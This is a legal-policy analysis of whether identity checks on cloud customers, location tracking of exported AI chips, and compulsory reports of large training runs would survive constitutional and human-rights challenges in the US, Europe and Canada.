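In both systems, requiring providers to keep identity files is less intrusive than requiring them to report the files to the government, but it does not always serve the aim as well. Officials must already suspect a customer before they ask for a file, while a report can reveal a customer nobody had suspected. This is presumably why the 2024 proposal kept identity files with the provider and required reports only of large training runs. The state can fairly argue that reports on a few dozen very large customers are necessary for that reason, but not reports on millions of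 small ones, which officials would never read. A middle course is to let an agency send the provider a name and ask whether that person is a customer, as American law enforcement already does with banks under the Patriot Act of 2001. The government then learns nothing about the provider's other customers, but the method helps only when officials have a name to ask about.

### Customers who hide who they are

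Opponents of KYC rules argue that they burden honest customers, while determined customers can evade them by renting through someone else or giving false details. This is partly true, but courts have seldom decided a case on that basis. The Breyer brothers argued that criminals could use false names or other people's phone cards. The Strasbourg judges answered that a duty can be useful even if some people get around it, and accepted that registration greatly simplified and sped up investigations. Judges in Washington gave a similar reply to TikTok's argument that China had easier ways to get Americans' data.

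The objection has more force at the balancing stage. The intrusion is hard to justify if a rule identifies ten million innocent customers and catches almost nobody, so a government should collect evidence of what the checks find, such as prosecutions for lying to a provider and customer files that led to front companies. The experience of banks is only partly encouraging, because they send regulators millions of reports a year and investigators use a small share of them.

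Evasion also affects how large an account should be before identity checks apply. A customer can easily keep up a false name on a small account paid for by card, but this is much harder on a contract for thousands of chips, where the provider's sales staff, engineers and lenders have their own reasons to know who the customer is and whether it can pay. Identity checks thus work best on the accounts that matter most for AI, so a government that limits them to those accounts loses less than one would expect from the number of customers it exempts.

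## Would location tracking of chips survive?

Even if an exporter vets a buyer thoroughly, the buyer can later move the chips to another country. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is close to passing, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect this after export. The closest American precedents are cases about government rules that made fishermen and truck drivers carry GPS trackers. Courts struck down one of these rules and upheld two others.

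### How a chip proves where it is

Most engineers favour locating an advanced AI chip by timing its replies to a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity and then returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

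*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the arithmetic for limiting how far a chip can be from a server that queries it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's query, T is 5 and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because radio links can be faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which holds however fast the connection is.

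Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies faster than that cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, and a chip in Johor should reply in a few milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but gains nothing, because a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is outside China.

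The method works less well near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 0.7 milliseconds to rule Kaliningrad out. Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS traced data from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Its trials with real signal times suggested that chips in their declared locations would often reply too slowly to meet the strict speed-of-light limit, perhaps more than half the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a verifier with several landmarks can look for the area where the circles around them overlap. The best published methods bring the typical error below 10 km, but only where landmarks are dense.

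The timing shows a chip's region but not its address. Owners would declare the address for a register, and officials would use the timing only to test whether the declaration is plausible. The register is therefore more sensitive than the timing data.

### Satellites, inspectors and remote switches

GPS can place a device to within about three metres, but it is poor evidence against someone who wants to cheat. The device calculates and reports its own position, and researchers have faked the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment. The signals also often fail to get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Officials would therefore learn more about honest owners from GPS than from timed signals, but less about dishonest ones.

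Inspectors can see the chips, but they also see everything else in the building, and they too can be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas, which carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to count.

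A "region-locked" chip would stop working, or work more slowly, if it could not prove its location. This goes further than tracking, and the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require it. IAPS's trials show why it would be hard to defend. If chips that report their true location still fail the check half the time, a lock that acted on each failure would shut down lawful data centres, whereas a tracking system would only prompt an inquiry.

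### The junkyard test

Officials who inspect a business without a warrant must normally let the owner put the demand to a neutral decision-maker first, as the motel owners in *Patel* established. Closely regulated industries are an exception, and the leading case on them is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger took cars apart in a Brooklyn junkyard. A state law let the police inspect such yards without a warrant, and when officers asked for his licence and his record of vehicles, he had neither. They searched the yard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three, reasoning that people who enter such a trade expect less privacy. It set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

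1. The government has a substantial interest behind its regulation of the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The rules provide an adequate substitute for a warrant: they tell owners that inspections will happen, and they limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York's law met all three requirements. Car theft was a serious problem, stolen cars passed through junkyards too quickly for inspectors to give notice, and the law limited inspections to business hours and to the records, vehicles and parts. Justice Brennan warned in dissent that if judges defined "closely regulated" loosely, few businesses would escape the label.

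### Charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico

In 2020 federal fisheries regulators ordered charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico to install trackers at their own expense. The trackers would report each boat's position at least hourly, day and night, all year, with limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water. The rule applied even when a captain was taking out his family rather than paying customers. Captains sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the rule down in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023).

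The tracker cost $3,000, more than a tenth of the roughly $26,000 a year that owners typically made after expenses, plus $40 to $75 a month in fees. The judges also counted the loss of privacy, which they called "massive", and found almost no benefit to weigh against these harms. Captains already had to declare every trip before leaving, including its purpose and the expected time and place of return, and then report their catch. The tracker would only confirm that a boat had left the dock. The judges accepted that an agency need not wait for violations before it checks what people report, but the government's lawyer could not name one captain who had reported falsely.

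These facts mattered because Congress had authorised only "necessary and appropriate" measures, which the judges read as requiring benefits that reasonably outweigh the costs. The agency also ignored the objection of several members of the public that the trackers violated their Fourth Amendment rights, and answered as if they had asked about the confidentiality of business data. The court treated each of these failings as enough to strike down the rule, though one of the three judges did not join the reasoning about costs.

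The judges wrote at the start of the opinion that the rule "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment, but they made clear in a footnote that they were not deciding the question. Two of them did conclude that charter fishing is not closely regulated. They insisted on looking at charter boats, which account for about 0.2 per cent of the fishing in the Gulf, rather than at fishing as a whole.

Little of this would help an owner of AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost chip makers under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Spread over a million exported chips, the higher figure would come to $12.50 a year per chip, and the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The data would also duplicate little of what officials already have. American officials know from export filings where a chip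 first went, but ordinary record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep an inventory of what is on site now. The main exception is a programme for pre-approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Chip owners also could not use most of the captains' legal arguments. The captains won because the fisheries statute did not authorise the trackers and because the agency had reasoned badly. The Chip Security Act would expressly authorise location checks, and it carries over the export statute's exemption from ordinary review of an agency's reasoning. An owner would have a better chance if Commerce imposed tracking under its general powers instead, but would have to show that the department had clearly exceeded them.

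### Lobster boats in Maine

Frank Thompson, a lobsterman on the Maine island of Vinalhaven, brought the case that comes closest to deciding the constitutional question. Since 2023 Maine has required lobstermen with federal permits to keep a tracker on their boats. The rule carries out a plan by the Atlantic states to keep endangered right whales out of fishing lines and improve data on the lobster stock. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the libertarian law firm Pacific Legal Foundation filed for Thompson, the device records the boat's position every minute while it moves and every six hours at its mooring. Thompson also used the boat for family outings and once took his daughter-in-law to the mainland to give birth.

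Thompson lost in the First Circuit's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), partly because of what each side had conceded. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw that second concession on appeal, but the judges would not let him, so they applied the *Burger* test without deciding whether it was the right one.

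Most of the argument was about the word "necessary". Thompson said that Maine could protect lobsters and whales with less tracking, such as by sending fewer signals or following boats only when they fished in federal waters. The judges replied that searching without a warrant must be necessary, but the method of searching need only reasonably serve the government's aim. Thompson's alternatives were also warrantless searches, so they did not help him, and the judges saw no place in the test for arguments about "the necessity of ping rates".

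They were less sure that the tracking was limited enough in time, because a device that searches constantly tests the limits of a doctrine built around occasional visits by inspectors. But lobstermen may haul their traps at any hour, so tracking them only during business hours would defeat the purpose, just as inspecting trucks only by day would miss those that travel at night. The tracker also treated every boat alike, which left officials no discretion to abuse. It sent only time and position, and did not open the boat to any wider search.

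Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Maine at first waived its right to respond, but the justices asked it for a response in June 2026, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026). They declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, which leaves about 1,200 lobstermen subject to tracking, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). The Court had decided *Chatrie*, on phone-location data, three months earlier. The justices often send a case back for reconsideration when a new decision might change the result, but they did not do so with Thompson's.

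Truck drivers lost a similar case in 2016, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation*. Federal law limits their driving hours, and regulators replaced paper logs of those hours with devices connected to the engine that record time, mileage and location. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, did not decide whether this was a search, because trucking is closely regulated and the rule would pass the *Burger* test even if it was. The rule was less intrusive than Maine's because the devices recorded location only to within about a mile, or ten miles when a driver used the truck privately. The same court had rejected an earlier version in 2011 because the regulators had not considered whether trucking companies would use the devices to harass drivers.

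### Is timing a signal a search at all?

The federal government would have no reason to repeat Maine's concession in a case about chips. Whether tracking is a search depends largely on *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a Jeep that Antoine Jones drove and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search. Five relied on the government's physical intrusion on private property to gather information, and the other four on how much 28 days of movements reveal.

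Pacific Legal Foundation argued that making a man bolt a tracker to his own boat is the same kind of intrusion. The First Circuit rejected comparisons with the Supreme Court's surveillance cases because those cases concerned criminal investigations. This is the weakest part of its opinion, because courts have also applied *Jones* outside criminal investigations. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied it to a civil programme that made a convicted sex offender wear an ankle monitor, and the Sixth Circuit has applied it to parking enforcement in Saginaw, Michigan, where officers chalked tyres to see how long cars had stayed.

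Even so, under *Jones* the owner of a chip gets much less protection than the owner of a boat would. Timing a signal attaches nothing to anyone's property, and the majority in *Jones* said that cases involving only electronic signals fall under the ordinary test, which asks what privacy a person can reasonably expect. A company has little reason to expect secrecy about which region its data centre is in. In the 1980s the Court also considered cases in which police hid radio beepers in containers of chemicals before suspects received them. It found no intrusion on the suspects' property, because they had accepted the containers with the beepers inside. Someone who buys a chip that can already answer a landmark server is in the same position.

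An owner who bought its chips before the rule would have a better argument if Commerce made it install new software on them. The chip maker would write the software, but courts treat a private company that acts on government orders as a government agent. If judges saw the forced update as an intrusion, the government would need some justification for the search, even though the intrusion is slight and the information is coarse. Most owners would probably still lose, but a legislature could avoid the argument by requiring the software only on new sales and relying on reports for chips already sold.

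Among the Chip Security Act's other mechanisms, inventory attestation is a reporting requirement, which courts have long allowed. An on-site audit of an American company's data centre in the United States would clearly be a search, even if a private auditor did it on government orders. But the Act covers only chips in foreign countries, where foreign owners generally have no Fourth Amendment rights. American owners have those rights even abroad. However, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in 2008 that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but do not require a warrant.

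### Are chip makers or data centres closely regulated?

If a court found a search, the government would want it to apply the more lenient *Burger* test. The Fifth Circuit considers four factors before applying that test: whether the industry has a history of warrantless searches, how extensive the regulation is, whether other states regulate in the same way, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated. The first three weigh against applying it to data centres. Data centres have no history of warrantless searches, and most of the rules they face, on building, noise, power and workplace safety, apply to many other businesses. Chip factories handle dangerous chemicals, but the Supreme Court refused in 1978 to let workplace-safety inspectors enter businesses in general without a warrant.

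The government's best candidate is the narrower field of exporting advanced AI chips. It could compare exporters with gun dealers, who accept a federal licence knowing that inspectors will look at their stock and records. The Supreme Court upheld such inspections in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). The controls on AI chips date only from 2022, which would ordinarily weaken the comparison. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court said that a long history of regulation cannot be essential, because a new and very dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could then never qualify. A government that regards AI as comparably dangerous would cite that reasoning.

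The government would struggle to persuade a court to recognise a new closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court has recognised none since *Burger*, which the Fifth Circuit takes as a reason for great caution, and the Fifth Circuit itself has added only coal mining and commercial trucking. Defining the industry narrowly also has a drawback for the government, since a data centre that buys its chips from a distributor and never exports anything would fall outside it.

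Export control gives location tracking a stronger legal basis than the *Burger* doctrine does. Customs officers can search goods leaving the country without a warrant, but only until the goods have left. After that, the government can rely on the licence. A buyer can agree to location checks as a condition of getting a restricted chip, and nobody has a constitutional right to export or import one. The condition must relate to the purpose of the licence, and location checks do, since the licence exists to keep chips out of particular countries. A condition that let officials read the customer's model would be much harder to connect to that purpose.

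The United States also claims authority over exported goods after they leave the country, so a foreign company that resells a chip unlawfully can face American penalties. In practice, as Avellar and Grunewald note, officials who want to trace a chip through foreign companies need access to those companies' records and perhaps their buildings, which usually requires the cooperation of foreign governments. A signal from the owner's machine requires less cooperation, which helps explain why Congress is interested in it.

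Even without either basis, Commerce could make the scheme comply with *Patel* by letting a company that objects ask an administrative judge to review the order to enrol its chips before it faces any penalty. One hearing about enrolment would be enough, because the later signals are automatic and no official chooses whom to check.

### Is a compulsory tracker a seizure or a taking?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures as well as unreasonable searches. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Routine location checks would hardly qualify, because a chip can answer a landmark server in negligible time. Remote disabling would be a seizure, since an owner whose chips stop working has lost most of what it paid for. To disable chips, the government would need a strong reason and would normally have to offer a prompt hearing.

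A plan that Avellar and Grunewald describe falls between these. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the matching chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. That is a seizure, though a short one. They argue that the burden would be small, because data centres already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. Officials could also lend a substitute while the chip was away.

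The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), New York had required landlords to let a cable company attach its equipment to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small. A tracker that the state owns and attaches to a boat, as in Maine, looks a little like that cable equipment. But the Court added that requiring landlords to install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors, would be a different matter. Location software on a chip is like the smoke detector, because the owner controls the machine and nobody else occupies it.

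A company could still argue that a regulation cost it so much that it amounted to a taking, but at $12.50 a chip that argument would fail. A duty to let auditors in is closer to a physical taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but it exempted ordinary government inspections and conditions reasonably attached to a licence. As with trade secrets, a successful claim would usually bring only money, and in *Loretto* the state had considered one dollar enough.

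The charter captains also argued that making them buy a tracker was "forced commerce", which Congress has no power to require. The Fifth Circuit did not decide the question. The argument would be weak against chip tracking, because the duty falls on people who have already chosen to trade in chips, and Congress's power over foreign trade is especially broad.

### Would a milder method catch as many smugglers?

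European and Canadian judges would ask for evidence of how much smuggling there is, and the estimates are uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for almost five simultaneous 100-day training runs of the size that California and New York regulate (10^26 FLOP). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Criminal cases brought since then, including the Super Micro indictment, have made that claim hard to defend.

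A court would probably not need the exact number of smuggled chips, because smuggling is hard to measure and even the low estimate is a serious breach of the controls. The number matters more at the balancing stage, where 10,000 smuggled chips would justify less intrusion than 300,000.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods of checking exports, and their ratings of how well each one works and how much access it needs come close to the comparison that a necessity test requires. Five of the methods that check location matter most here:

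| Method | What officials learn | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export paperwork | Where the chip was sent | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and later resale |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, and whatever else is in the room | High | Invasive | Expensive; staged equipment |
| Cameras or a guided video tour | Much the same, through a lens | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or AI-generated footage |
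| Random return of chips | Whether a chosen chip arrives in time | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas with copied serial numbers |
| Timed signals | The chip's rough region | High | Not invasive | Cannot see chips until someone installs them |

On these ratings, a company would struggle to name a method that is milder than timed signals and works as well. Paperwork is equally mild but detects little. A government that wants to inspect every site would have a harder case, because the company can argue that signals achieve most of the same result without anyone entering the building. German judges would ask whether the signals work as well as inspections, and Canadian judges would ask whether they still achieve the government's aim in a real and substantial way.

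A chip in a crate cannot respond to a server, so location signals miss any diversion between the port and the data centre. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, but it has had little use against determined smugglers, and someone who controls a landmark server can falsify its timings. These gaps would justify some inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signals for everyone, adding a video check when a signal looks wrong, and visiting in person for high-risk exports or unresolved doubts. This order would suit a proportionality court because each step intrudes more than the one before, but on fewer owners and for a stated reason.

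Sampling reduces the burden further. Suppose a company has secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips. If officials ask to see 30 chosen at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one missing. A rule requiring regular physical inspection of every chip would therefore be hard to call necessary for detecting large-scale diversion.

Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which would let owners move incriminating equipment off-site before the auditors came, and wants random or very short-notice visits instead. The *Burger* test, however, favours certainty and regularity. Scheduling inspections by lottery can satisfy both, because owners know that visits will happen, nobody can predict the day, and officials can't single out companies they dislike.

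American courts would not make this comparison for a closely regulated industry, at least if they followed the First Circuit. Thompson's suggestion of fewer signals did not persuade the First Circuit, but a court in Ottawa or Luxembourg would have expected Maine to explain why it had rejected it. In Europe, the frequency of the checks would therefore need its own justification. Moving a rack of servers takes days of planning and work, so a daily check would catch nearly as much as a check every minute, and a drafter who demanded constant signals would have to explain what the extra ones were for.

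### The location of a machine and of a person in Europe

European human-rights law on tracking developed through cases about people. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police investigating bombings hid a GPS receiver in the car of Bernhard Uzun's suspected accomplice and tracked Uzun's journeys in it for about three months. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this interfered with his private life, but found it less intrusive than watching or listening to him, and proportionate to the crimes. In *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), the Court ruled four to three against a medical salesman whose employer had used GPS data from his company car to help justify dismissing him. In both cases, the vehicle's location mattered because it showed where a person was.

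Tracking a chip in a data-centre rack, unlike tracking a car, does not normally follow a person's movements. Under EU law, data are personal only if they relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the fact that a particular chip is somewhere in southern Spain normally does not. The owner could then rely only on its property and business rights, and judges would have little concern about a burden of a few euros per chip. They would look more closely at how well officials protected the register of chip addresses.

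EU law already requires closer tracking than this. Fishing vessels of 12 metres or more must report their position by satellite, and new lorries must carry tachographs, which record where a driver starts and finishes the working day and where the lorry is after every three hours of driving. Both requirements reveal people's movements, but no European court appears to have struck down either one. A government could argue that if it may track fishing crews to protect fish stocks, it may also track chips to enforce a security measure.

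The argument is weaker when data about a chip is also data about a person. A freelance developer who buys one data-centre chip and runs it at home has in effect registered a home address, and regular signals could show when the machine is on. Setting a minimum number of chips or exempting individuals would avoid this, and the exempt buyers would matter little for large-scale training unless smugglers used them to buy in bulk. Inspections involve more personal data than signals do, because a video tour of a data centre records the faces and voices of the staff who give it. Officials would need a reason to keep such recordings and a date for deleting them, but data-protection rules would seldom require either for a table of serial numbers and response times.

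## Would compulsory reports of large training runs survive?

A chip's reply to a server can show roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. To learn about training, a government has to ask the developer or the cloud company that rents out the chips. American courts would readily uphold a reporting requirement under the Fourth Amendment, because *Morton Salt* lets an agency demand reports that are definite and relevant. The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle, since a duty to report compels a company to speak. In Europe, the company would argue that the duty burdens its business and exposes its trade secrets.

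### When is a report compelled speech?

The right to speak includes a right to stay silent. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1943, when it stopped West Virginia from making schoolchildren salute the flag. Companies must still file tax returns and list ingredients, and Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) calls the case law on such commercial disclosures uneasy and shifting. A court has to choose among three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

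- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what a speaker must say.
- *Central Hudson* (1980) applies a form of intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary, though in practice judges accept a reasonable fit.
- *Zauderer* (1985) covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". These need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

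The *Zauderer* test came from a dispute over an advertisement in which a lawyer, Philip Zauderer, told readers that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio required him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which litigates for business, argues that the test should apply only where a disclosure prevents this kind of deception. Six federal appeals courts have applied it more widely, including to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

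*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the easy *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the law and refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice, partly because abortion is controversial. It also held that a separate rule, which made unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence, would fail even *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was too burdensome. An AI developer would cite that second holding against any reporting requirement that the state justified by a catastrophe that had not happened.

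### California's two defeats in 2024

California lost twice in 2024 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, over laws that required companies to report more than facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the law required social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. They suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its existing content policies. In early 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the challenged provisions.

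*NetChoice v. Bonta* is closer to AI regulation. A California law required online businesses to assess in writing how a new service might harm children before offering it, if children were likely to use it, and to give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. The judges ruled against the law even though the attorney general had to keep the assessments confidential. They held that it forced businesses to give opinions about harmful content and, in effect, made them censors for the state. Applying strict scrutiny, they suggested that California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents or enforced existing criminal laws.

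In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit later upheld a duty to report facts to a state agency. Drug companies had challenged an Oregon law that made them explain large price increases and report figures such as revenue and profit. The judges treated the reports as commercial speech, although they were not advertisements, and upheld the requirements without deciding whether *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* applied. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an article in the appellate newsletter *Part of the Appeal*, concludes that the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to a reporting duty only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

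That ruling may not last. The drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and on 22 June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, objects in its petition that under this reasoning a state need only say it wants to correct an information gap about a product. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that the decision applied settled law and created no conflict among the appeals courts.

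A dispute over climate reporting supports the same conclusion as the two defeats and *Stolfi* taken together. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended a California law requiring companies to describe their climate-related financial risks, but left in place a companion law requiring them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The law firm FBT Gibbons infers in *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* that the judges saw a bigger free-speech problem in narrative than in numbers. The inference is plausible, but O'Melveny, another firm, points out that the one-page order gave no reasons.

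### Numbers and judgments about a training run

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies this distinction to what a government could make cloud providers report about their customers. Lisa Lu argues that a government can probably make a provider report when a training run took place and how much compute it used. These are undisputed facts that the provider already records to run its business. The 2024 Commerce proposal went further, because it covered models that could help with malicious cyber activity and did not say who would decide which models those were. A provider would have had to guess what a customer's model was for and what it could do, often without being able to see it. Lu thinks a court would regard these guesses as opinion and apply a stricter test.

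The first half of her argument seems right, though *Zauderer* is a less secure basis for it than when she wrote, because a federal judge has since declined to use that test in a case on AI training data, described below. A compute report would probably survive *Central Hudson* as well, since the state could hardly ask for less than a number and two dates. It is less clear whether a confidential report to a security agency is commercial speech at all. Judge Lucy Koh upheld Oregon's drug pricing reports because they were meant to help the drug market work better, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect*. A secret report on training runs would not inform customers, so the government would have to argue more narrowly that the report contains nothing political, or else show that it passes strict scrutiny.

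Compute figures also involve some judgment. A developer must decide which experiments belong to a run, and whether to count the chips that generated its synthetic data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The revoked American order also covered planned runs, so part of the report was a forecast. But none of this resembles taking sides on hate speech. Accountants estimate the value of a company's assets every year, and nobody regards those estimates as compelled opinion.

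Lu's distinction is harder to apply to developers, who know their own models much better than a cloud provider does. Better knowledge does not turn an opinion into a fact, and the online businesses in *NetChoice* knew their own services too. Applied to the contents of the proposed and existing reports, the cases suggest the following:

| What the report must contain | Example | Prospects in an American court |
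|---|---|---|
| Chips, FLOP and dates of a run | Revoked federal order | Very good |
| Results of safety tests already done | Revoked federal order | Good |
| The developer's existing safety policy | Parts of California's SB 53 | Good, on the exception suggested in *X Corp.* |
| The developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Uncertain |
| A provider's view of what a customer's model could do | 2024 cloud proposal | Poor |

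SB 53's risk summaries might not survive review, for two reasons. The statute defines catastrophic risk, so a developer has to discuss its model in the state's terms. Researchers also disagree about how likely such risks are, and the Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, because scientists disputed the danger. California could answer that those warnings put the state's conclusion on the product, whereas SB 53 leaves a developer free to report that it found no serious risk.

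A compute threshold also has an advantage for free speech that its critics tend to overlook. If the duty to report depends on what a model could do, somebody has to judge the model before anyone knows whether a report is due. With a compute threshold, the legislature has made that judgment in advance and the company only counts operations. But the number of operations tracks danger less closely than a good assessment of the model would.

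### xAI's case against California

The first court test of an AI transparency law concerns training data, not compute. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they trained on, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

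Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, and he rejected xAI's claim that the law was really about political bias. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than it needed to, but wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

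xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California on the speech claim, which is notable for an organisation that exists to defend free expression.

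No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to SB 53 or to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that campaigners rate xAI's chances on appeal as low, but fear a broad ruling that would put both laws and a similar one in Illinois at risk. A duty to report compute would be less vulnerable than these laws. Even if the judges applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, the federal government could defend compute reports by citing national security, which courts readily accept as a compelling interest. California's main interest in AB 2013, by contrast, is helping customers choose a product. The federal government also has a better record under strict scrutiny than the states, as Winkler's figures showed.

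The trade-secret claim depends more on how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law makes it disclose anything valuable. xAI has itself posted a summary while it sues. But AB 2013 also covers models released since January 2022, before the legislature passed it, and under *Monsanto* a company has the strongest claim over information it created while it could still expect secrecy. A duty to report old training runs would raise the same problem, so a drafter would do better to start with new ones.

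### Does a compute threshold pick out dangerous models?

The weakest part of a training report is the reason for demanding it from one developer and not another. These five models show why:

| Model | Approximate training FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, which designs proteins (2024) | 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
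| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3, from xAI (2025) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4, from xAI (2025) | Over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The developers published the figures for ESM3 and Llama, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the others. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, so the EU's presumption applied to Llama, the older and less efficient model, but not to DeepSeek-V3. Anyone has been able to download Llama 3.1 405B since July 2024, and no catastrophe has followed. A biological model such as ESM3 falls far below both thresholds, although misuse of biology is among legislators' greatest fears. The revoked American order's lower threshold for biological models would have covered a model of ESM3's size.

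Better training methods widen the gap every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 27 months (8 × log₂10). A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models whose abilities have become ordinary, while developers become able to reach newly dangerous abilities without crossing it. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which training thresholds don't count. Lu adds that a customer could avoid notice by splitting a project into smaller runs that no provider would report.

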